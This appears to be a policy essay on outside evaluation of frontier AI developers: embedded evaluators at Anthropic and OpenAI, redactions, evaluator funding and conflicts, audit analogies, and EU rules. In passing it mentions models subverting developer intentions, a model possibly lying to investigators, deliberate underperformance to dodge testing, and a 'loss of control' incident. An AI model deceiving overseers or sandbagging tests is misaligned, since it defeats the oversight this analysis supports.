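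The paper also recommends that audit conclusions lapse when their assumptions stop being true. Suppose an auditor finds a training run acceptably safe on the assumption that the model has no internet access. If a configuration error then opens a connection, as happened at OpenAI in September, the conclusion should expire at once, whereas an annual certificate would stay on the company's website until the following year.

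### The September pledges

On 12 September Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down and proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so. Sam Altman matched the pledge the same day, promising independent evaluators at OpenAI "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

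The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, signed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. OpenAI describes its commitment under the Accord as one to "independent assessments of our safety controls", in a post quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is a much easier promise to keep than "employee-like access", because a short review of selected systems might satisfy it, whereas any employee can compare the access evaluators get with their own.

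### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and internal tools equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

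METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides defined beforehand. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access. Those in the bottom tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. METR is the only evaluator so far in the top tier, which gives employee-level access, though Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and has had early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

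Anthropic compares the scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access but overstates its authority, because METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank cannot send its examiners home because it dislikes their findings.

### Four evaluators inside OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. ITPro reported the announcement alongside a lawsuit by California. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the July attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

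Apollo has published the fullest account of its terms, and thezvi quotes some of them. Its team will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring could detect the reasoning behind it.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
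|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Duration | Since October; no end date reported | Four months |
| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Four agreed claims, for agreed models and periods |
| Systems and records | Tools comparable to those of the company's own risk assessors | Relevant code and data, training results with reasoning and rewards, and queries to checkpoints |
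| Staff | Free to share information outside listed categories | Pre-approved by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names |
| Redaction | Narrow, predefined categories | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | No company veto; METR can comment on redactions | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

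The two teams are the same size and differ mainly in their rules. At Anthropic, staff may share information unless it falls into a listed category. At OpenAI, an employee must be on a list before a substantive conversation can begin, and if anyone else approaches Apollo, the team must involve OpenAI first.

OpenAI also bars Apollo from publishing what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule is reasonable because a casual remark may be wrong or half remembered. But a company will sometimes be especially reluctant to confirm the remarks most worth publishing, and Apollo may not have access to the documents it needs to establish them independently.

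The other agreements are narrower still. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample checkpoints, training records and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. Before METR can carry out a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, the two must still agree on its scope.

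Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, with a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027. It cannot tell the public what it learns about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders have most reason to ask about after this year's incidents. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. As thezvi remarks, this looks a lot like contract work.

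Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks staff interviews matter because employees point out what outside researchers have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally.

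thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators and the investigations themselves, but concludes that the arrangement falls well short of Altman's pledge. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check would be an audit, and it is the job for which staff conversations and internal messages are most useful. OpenAI may well have met its commitment under the Accord, which says more about the Accord than about the access.

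### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published the most detailed outside account so far of how a frontier developer works. The embedded team did not produce it. Anthropic and METR had started the process earlier in the year, and METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October under a separate agreement. Anthropic gave them measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, training compute figures, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for future ones, and let them interview researchers.

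METR's main estimate is of a pace in October 2026 twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate applies only to performance on well-defined tasks.

Part of the evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Scores on Anthropic's version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* At the old pace, the past year's progress would have taken about 23 months, with a range of 18 to 34 months across the interval. The range of 1.3 to 3 is wider because it reflects METR's judgement about all the evidence, not just the statistical uncertainty in one index.

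METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but considers that number very uncertain. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous work plays a smaller part for now.

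In informal polls on Slack, employees using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's productivity is different from a company's pace. Some arithmetic shows how both figures could be true. If AI makes a share s of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

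1 / ((1 − s) + s/12)

If s is 55%, an invented figure, the result is about 2. The unchanged 45% of the work, such as waiting for a large experiment to finish, would limit the overall gain.

The assessment also shows what an outsider misses by studying only released models. METR included three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. An earlier estimate in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, made without these data, put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Internal access gave METR more recent evidence and let it look for causes, but it did not overturn the earlier result, since the gap between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty.

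METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, although it is not confident of this. It also says its main estimate could be off in either direction. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. But some growth rates may have risen again lately, and more automation could speed up progress further.

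### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which carries a German translation of METR's text, the report includes a table of important evidence that METR could or could not discuss. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

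Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risk METR was worried about. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

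The safety half of this argument is good. If a particular training method explains much of the acceleration, publishing it could help every competitor. It is less clear why the argument should cover most of the evidence METR found informative, and thezvi particularly regretted losing the analysis of bottlenecks. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. McCandlish gives both safety and commercial reasons for the whole set of redactions, so a reader cannot tell which ones protect the public and which protect the company's commercial position.

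METR itself gives the strongest reply, that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important. This reliance matters more because researchers at METR and Anthropic are so unsure how to fit the evidence together. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that on her reading Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, as thezvi reports. In its formal review, METR said only that this was plausible, and Anthropic had said in August that it did not believe it had crossed the threshold. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because they lack most of the important evidence.

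METR (2025) found the redactions in an earlier Anthropic risk report justified on balance and accurately marked. In its March review of another report, METR (2026) asked how much Anthropic had redacted, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests fairly against society's, and whether the missing material was important. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey in it provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic did not prevent METR from publishing this finding. In practice, METR has been fairly free to publish unwelcome conclusions but less free to show the evidence for them.

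The embedded team's terms may improve on this. Anthropic could remove anything non-public from the November assessment, whereas the October terms limit it to removing predefined categories of information. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes these as "areas such as" customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. If the full list is about that short, Anthropic could not redact most of the evidence in a similar report next year, but if the list also covers anything that might help a competitor, little has changed. The embedded team's first substantial report should show which is true.

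### The dismissals at OpenAI

Access to staff does little to help evaluators if staff are afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi's summary, the company said they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety.

The three have since criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and say the agreements make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access during the week of the departure. Balesni asked colleagues why anyone needed to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer.

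An outsider cannot judge whether OpenAI treated the researchers fairly without knowing what they shared, with whom and under which rules. A company that admits evaluators needs its staff to respect limits on confidential information, and breaking those limits can be a legitimate reason to dismiss someone. The criticism of the November terms could be right even if the dismissals were justified.

Either way, thezvi expects the dismissals to discourage others. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list wants to raise a concern with Apollo, the company will now hear about the approach before any real conversation. Three colleagues who worked with outside investigators have also just lost their jobs. Even a loyal employee with nothing improper to say might keep quiet.

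### What a law would have to guarantee

Some of these terms can stay in contracts. Legislators have no reason to fix the size of a team or to require office space, and a right to read all of a company's Slack messages would expose many private conversations unrelated to safety. A law could instead require the developer to hand over any record relevant to the assessment, whatever software it is stored in. In a lawsuit like California's, a court can order a company to produce relevant internal messages that none of OpenAI's assessors can now read.

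The law should protect the evaluator's control over scope. METR wanted to survey misbehaviour broadly at OpenAI but got access to only one training run. A law should define the question, such as whether a developer's precautions for a run are adequate, and let the evaluator decide which models, records and periods are relevant. The developer could still object to a request on security grounds, but it would have to justify the objection to someone outside the company. This matters because Apollo's existing terms let OpenAI withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, which together could cover almost anything.

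Staff need a right to answer an evaluator's questions without asking their employer first, and protection from dismissal if they do so within rules made clear beforehand. Anthropic's approach of letting staff discuss anything except listed subjects would be easier to write into a statute than a list of approved subjects that the company can shorten. A law would also have to stop a developer from ending an assessment early because it was going badly, which a voluntary contract may well allow.

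At a minimum, an evaluator should be able to publish its conclusions without permission, along with a description of what the developer removed and how much it mattered. The developer should have a short period to correct factual errors, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, and should be allowed to redact only the kinds of information listed in the statute.

McCandlish's problem remains, because some of the best evidence might help other developers go faster. To get round it, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, a regulator. Under a law with consequences attached, the regulator should always get the full report. In November, an agency with the complete METR report could have examined the bottleneck analysis, asked Anthropic why it believed it was below its threshold, and called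 in other experts under the same duty of secrecy. It could also have read employee statements that a company had refused to confirm for publication.

A developer and an evaluator cannot give a regulator legal powers through a voluntary contract. Giving a regulator those powers would also gather the most sensitive findings about several competing companies in one government office, which would need security at least as good as the companies' own.

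## Who may evaluate, and who pays

A right to publish does little for an evaluator that is afraid to use it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new state laws on AI auditors, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). A state licence would not remove that worry if developers still decided who did the next assessment.

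### How an evaluator loses independence

Fees are the obvious way for AI companies to influence evaluators. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, warn that an evaluator that needs repeat business from AI companies has a reason to produce favourable assessments. This incentive matters even without fraud. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite research on financial auditing in which such incentives systematically biased findings towards what management wanted.

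Free computing credits are a payment in kind. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigators spent $400,000 in credits from OpenAI on GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used to read the agents' messages. The model came from the same family as one in the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. A grant could have covered the bill, but the money would still have gone to OpenAI, and the company would hardly have let METR send OpenAI's internal transcripts to a competitor's model. An open model running on the investigators' own machines would avoid both problems, if it was good enough at the job.

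Evaluators' shareholdings are harder to see from outside. Many of the people qualified for this work come from AI companies, and Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees often cannot sell their shares for some time. A former Anthropic employee who still held shares this autumn, as the company prepared to sell stock to the public, would have had a financial interest in what METR said about it. An assessor may also hope for a job at the company they are assessing. Barring everyone who has worked for a developer would be too strict. METR's staff includes former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026), and they are some of the people best able to tell when a company's explanation doesn't make sense.

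All these conflicts are worse when they are not disclosed. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. OpenAI had paid for it, but an agreement barred Epoch from saying so until OpenAI announced its model o3. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 25.2% on the test, while earlier models had scored no more than 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most of the 60-odd mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI had also seen many of the problems and solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train on them. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was accurate but said Epoch could not vouch for it without running its own test on problems OpenAI had not seen. Epoch later admitted it should have pushed harder to disclose the arrangement.

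Evaluators who take no money from developers still need future access from them. METR takes no fees from developers, but it acknowledged in its Frontier Risk Report that its need for good relations with companies had affected the work. It let companies withdraw silently, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim. This suggests that changing who pays would solve only part of the problem.

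### Donations at METR, fees at Apollo

METR relies on donations. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers.

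That last rule is stricter than an earlier one. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from developers' employees if the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, she listed this policy and the free use of models as examples of METR's conflicting incentives. The present rule still leaves a gap, since a donor who has never worked for a developer may own shares in one.

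Donors' views can also influence an evaluator. Infobae notes that several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into the dangers of AI. An evaluator that depended on such donors might have a reason to find danger, the opposite of the bias that depending on developers might create. METR's record is somewhat reassuring, because METR has agreed with companies that particular models posed little catastrophic risk.

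Apollo Research has taken the opposite approach. It generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It won't accept payment that depends on the result, or separate grants and investments from organisations whose models it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Employees with a financial interest in a company can't take part in that company's evaluation. Apollo presents this as a policy for a young industry and leaves open other ways of paying later.

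In January Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It expected demand for its services to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. Investors led by the venture capital firm 50Y funded a separate product arm, which is building tools to monitor AI coding agents. Apollo reserved the third seat on its board, and a sixth if the board grows, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo took the first of these seats.

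A mission director can object to a bad decision but cannot remove the influence of the product arm's customers. Apollo wants to sell first to companies leading the development or use of AI agents, including the developers it evaluates. Apollo is already assessing OpenAI's monitoring, so if OpenAI bought its tools, Apollo would be judging its own product.

### A few dozen people and several billion dollars

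METR has become better funded. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, raised about $38 million for a joint project by METR and the research organisation RAND. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. In August 2026 it announced that it had secured about $71 million in six months. Donors often spread a commitment over several years, so the $71 million doesn't show that METR's annual budget has grown fivefold since 2024.

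Still, $71 million is about seven times what the US government's testing centre receives in a year. It is less than 1% of the $10 billion that a company must have spent on AI over three years to enter the FRONTIER Act's top tier. It is also far less than the possible price of a single evaluator. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, now one of its four outside assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. A developer could also end an evaluator's independence by buying it, which rules about fees would not prevent.

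Qualified staff are scarcer than money. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, so a team of six, the number now working inside Anthropic, would be about a quarter of them. Barnes has said that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its new funds, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR needs people who understand how developers train their models, but developers want the same people and can pay them more. A law requiring ten companies to undergo deep assessments every year would need several more organisations of METR's quality, which licensing cannot create.

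### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Other industries have tried most of the possible arrangements for paying auditors, and factory inspections in India provide good experimental evidence. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year trial they ran with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat.

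Gujarat already required many factories to have their pollution audited, but each factory chose and paid its auditor. The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules. At those plants, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then remeasured the same pollutants at a random sample of plants. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on accuracy.

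Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the biggest cuts at the worst polluters. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives, not from which firms took part.

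A simple inequality shows why. Suppose an unwelcome report raises an auditor's chance of losing a client by p, and the client's future business is worth V. A recheck catches a false report with probability q, and getting caught costs the auditor L. Leaving conscience aside, honesty pays when

q × L > p × V

A hypothetical AI evaluator has a contract worth $2 million a year and expects to keep it for five years, so V is $10 million. If a harsh report makes it 20 percentage points more likely to lose the contract, honesty costs it $2 million on average. If getting caught would also cost it $10 million, rechecks would have to catch more than 20% of false reports to make honesty worthwhile. Random assignment brings p close to zero, so even occasional rechecks are enough.

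The trial changed how auditors were assigned, paid and rechecked all at once, so we can't tell which change mattered most. It does show that making audits compulsory achieves little by itself, because the law already required them under the old system.

### Enron and the Boeing 737 MAX

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work, so Andersen risked losing both sources of income if it challenged the accounts. Koivula and Tlaie say Andersen deliberately ignored the wrongdoing to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

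Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors of listed companies from selling those clients most kinds of consulting and requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand over after five years. The act also created a board to inspect the auditors, which listed companies fund through a compulsory fee. But each company still hires and pays its own auditor, through a committee of independent directors.

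The 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a government delegates its own work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised certain Boeing employees to do much of the certification on its behalf. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of readings from one faulty sensor. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from the FAA. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful late in development, and key FAA officials did not know. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

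### Which lessons carry over to AI

The size of the audit fee matters less than everything else the client buys, so an AI evaluator that sells monitoring software or research to the company it assesses is in a similar position to Andersen. Much as Boeing changed MCAS late, a developer can keep training a model after an evaluator has tested it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

The comparison with Boeing's staff is weaker. METR's people at Anthropic remain METR employees, so Anthropic can't pass them over for promotion. The FAA also had experienced engineers who could in principle have checked Boeing's work. The US testing centre would find it much harder to check an AI evaluator's work on its present budget. A government that can't check the work it delegates has to take the delegate's word for it.

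A regulator could assign evaluators to AI developers at random, but this would help less than it did in Gujarat. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, while the United States has perhaps five to ten frontier developers and only a few evaluators able to examine any one subject, so the same evaluators and developers would keep meeting. The regulator would also have to draw at random within each specialty, to avoid assigning biologists to test for deception. The 20% in the example above might fall to 5%, but probably not to zero.

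Rechecking is the hardest part to copy. An engineer can return to a chimney, measure its dust and compare the result with a legal limit. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the same input to an AI system can produce different outputs depending on the version, the settings or chance, so a system that passed last month may not pass today. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, so two honest evaluators could also disagree. A second team could still catch laziness and fabrication, though not poor judgement, by repeating a sample of tests on a stored checkpoint with the same settings and checking that the first team had read the records it cited.

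### Who should pay

| Who pays | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, by contract | Money grows with the amount of work | The evaluator needs the client |
| Philanthropists | No fee from the company | Donors may leave, or have interests of their own |
| Developers, through a common fund or levy | No company pays its own assessor directly | Somebody must run the fund and resist its contributors |
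| Taxpayers | Accountable to the public, with access to secret information | Budgets and independence depend on politicians |

Philanthropy has given METR more freedom than fees would have, but it is a poor way to fund assessments that the law requires. If a foundation changed its priorities, developers would still need assessments and might find nobody able to do them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the field needs "a viable business model".

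Public money suits the most sensitive work. In discussing who should design tests, Thurnherr and colleagues list secure handling of information and independence as advantages of a state institute, and cost as a disadvantage. They cite a review of nine auditing regimes in which government bodies, or private auditors they chose, tended to do more where the risks were high and the information sensitive. But too much government involvement could make a regime less efficient. For AI, this favours using state testers for tasks such as checking whether a model can use classified knowledge of pathogens, and leaving private groups free to experiment elsewhere.

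Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to which each top AI company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which in 2025 would have meant about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors in place of the companies. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to help set it up. This is a reasonable start, but the Forum belongs to the developers, and a company that disliked the results could stop contributing. A compulsory levy collected by a regulator would be safer.

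The rate of a levy matters too. At 0.05% of all AI development spending, a company that had spent $10 billion over three years would owe $5 million, or about $1.7 million a year. That would cover four investigations that used as much computing credit as METR's did in July, with nothing left for salaries. At 0.5%, still a small share of its spending, the company would owe about $17 million a year, which could support a serious team.

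### Who should choose

If developers choose from a list of approved evaluators, they can look for a lenient one. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this with the bond market before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She wants companies and governments to pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed, Jefferson Public Radio reported. Even with pooled money, developers could still shop for a lenient evaluator unless someone else made the choice.

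More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter this autumn proposing a different remedy. They want developers to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff, and to use evaluators that keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. Using several evaluators at once would make it harder for a developer to hide a problem by choosing a lenient one. But evaluators are scarce and this would quickly occupy many of them, so it makes most sense for the largest models and for disputed findings.

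A serious objection to all compulsory schemes comes from Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. He argues that organisations often do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Anthropic's staff might well talk more freely to an evaluator the company had invited than to one the law required it to admit. In Gujarat, however, compulsory audits worked badly when the plants controlled them and much better when the plants did not, which suggests that how an audit is designed matters more than whether it is compulsory.

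The best arrangement is probably for a regulator to assign evaluators, pay them from a levy and let developers object for stated reasons, such as poor security or an evaluator's stake in a competitor. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors after a set period. The drawback is that each new team would have to start again, and METR needed about 11 weeks to understand how Anthropic's research was speeding up. Replacing the lead assessor every few years, as American law requires for financial audits, would keep more knowledge than replacing the whole team.

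### Whether METR and Apollo would want the job, and could have it

METR has cautiously supported a legal basis for this work. It once wrote that third-party evaluators should have formal arrangements and guaranteed access before developers scale up or deploy new frontier models. It invited interest in its own evaluations and in helping governments or other auditors run tests it had designed. Its *AI action plan comment*, sent to the US government in March 2025, recommended preparing for required reports on training runs and outside oversight of safety plans above some threshold of scale. METR did not ask for a licence in any of these statements. It might prefer to invent methods and leave routine assessments to others, which could be a better use of its few researchers.

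Apollo Research argues that third-party assessments of training runs should become standard, and says it intends to carry them out. The assessments would cover checkpoints, reward signals and how the developer responded to warning signs, which is close to what a compute-triggered law would require. Apollo already charges fees and expects the market to grow, so it also has a commercial reason to want such a law.

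METR and Apollo would both face questions about their other work. METR helped to design the first safety frameworks, and its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) listed advising companies on such policies among its plans for 2026. METR could fairly check whether a company had followed a framework it advised on, but it would be a poor judge of whether the framework was good enough. Apollo worked with OpenAI on scheming in the model o3 and still does joint research with developers. If a developer adopted a training method from one of these projects, Apollo would have an interest in finding that it worked.

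Excluding every organisation that has advised a developer or done research with one would rule out almost everyone with the necessary experience. A narrower rule would bar an evaluator from judging its own advice, research or products for a few years, and from selling other services to a company while assessing it. Under this rule, METR could assess most of what Anthropic does. Apollo could assess OpenAI if it did not sell OpenAI monitoring tools, but Goodfire could not both help debug OpenAI's training runs and certify them. The FRONTIER Act's licensing tests will have to make a similar distinction.

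Somebody must also enforce ethical standards for evaluators. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, recommends professional associations that publish these standards, investigate complaints and can expel members who break them. Accountants and engineers have bodies like this. An association would struggle to discipline its members in a field of a few dozen organisations where most senior people know one another, so the regulator should keep its own power to remove evaluators.

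## Laws that already require outside assessment

Existing laws mostly let developers choose and pay their own evaluators, as in the European Union and Illinois, the two places that expect frontier developers to bring in outsiders. California has standards for evaluators but no law requiring frontier developers to hire one. A bill in New York would create that requirement. None of the four requires a developer to get an outsider's approval before starting a training run.

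### The European Code of Practice

The AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, but the provider can use its own staff. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025) adds a commitment to involve outsiders. Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act or show this some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

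Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that the Act requires providers of very capable models to have external experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That is true of companies that follow the Code, but a company that doesn't could argue that the Act allows internal testing.

Under the Code, both the developer's own staff and independent external evaluators test the model as part of the full risk assessment before release. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The evaluators should get whatever access the tests need, which may include activations, the chain of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The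 developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs without permission, so it can't easily learn the tests.

The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra. A developer that allowed only a fifth of the suggested time would be expected to explain why.

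A signatory can skip outside tests in two situations. One is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. A model qualifies only if the developer foresees no materially different danger, its scores on quick benchmarks are at most trivially higher, and nothing else suggests a greater risk. A real advance at the frontier should not qualify, because it will score higher, though a model that deliberately underperformed might. The reference model can also be one that went on sale before the Code appeared in July 2025, unless there is good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A new model could therefore be exempt from outside testing because it is similar to a model that outsiders never tested.

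The other exception applies when a developer looks for a qualified evaluator but fails to appoint one. The developer must start the search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Some developers may need this exception, because there are only a few dozen evaluators in the world. But the Code sets no minimum fee, so a developer could offer too little and truthfully report that no suitable evaluator had accepted.

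Evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A single paid contract probably doesn't break this rule, but an organisation that earned most of its income from OpenAI would struggle to meet it when testing an OpenAI model.

The developer sends the results to the AI Office in a report on the model, and publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It also decides whether the results show an unacceptable risk, using criteria it wrote itself. It has promised not to go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced any risk it judges unacceptable. In principle this could halt a training run, but only if the developer itself makes that judgment.

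### The Commission's own evaluations

The AI Office can evaluate a model itself instead of relying on the developer's judgement. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it may do this if the documents it has gathered are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the EU's scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts to do the work, and a provider that refuses access can be fined.

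*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has applied since 10 August, sets out the European Commission's powers in detail. The Commission can demand access to a model's parameters, source code and hosting infrastructure, and can inspect and change the model's state while it runs. Its access can match or exceed that of the provider's own employees, which is more than even METR has at Anthropic. It can also order the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

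The Commission also chooses the experts, usually after a public call, and the provider may object if it gives reasons. In judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contract with that provider or another over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo both have recent agreements with OpenAI. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude them, which is sensible given how few alternatives there are. But the Commission would need to explain its choice if it appointed either to examine OpenAI.

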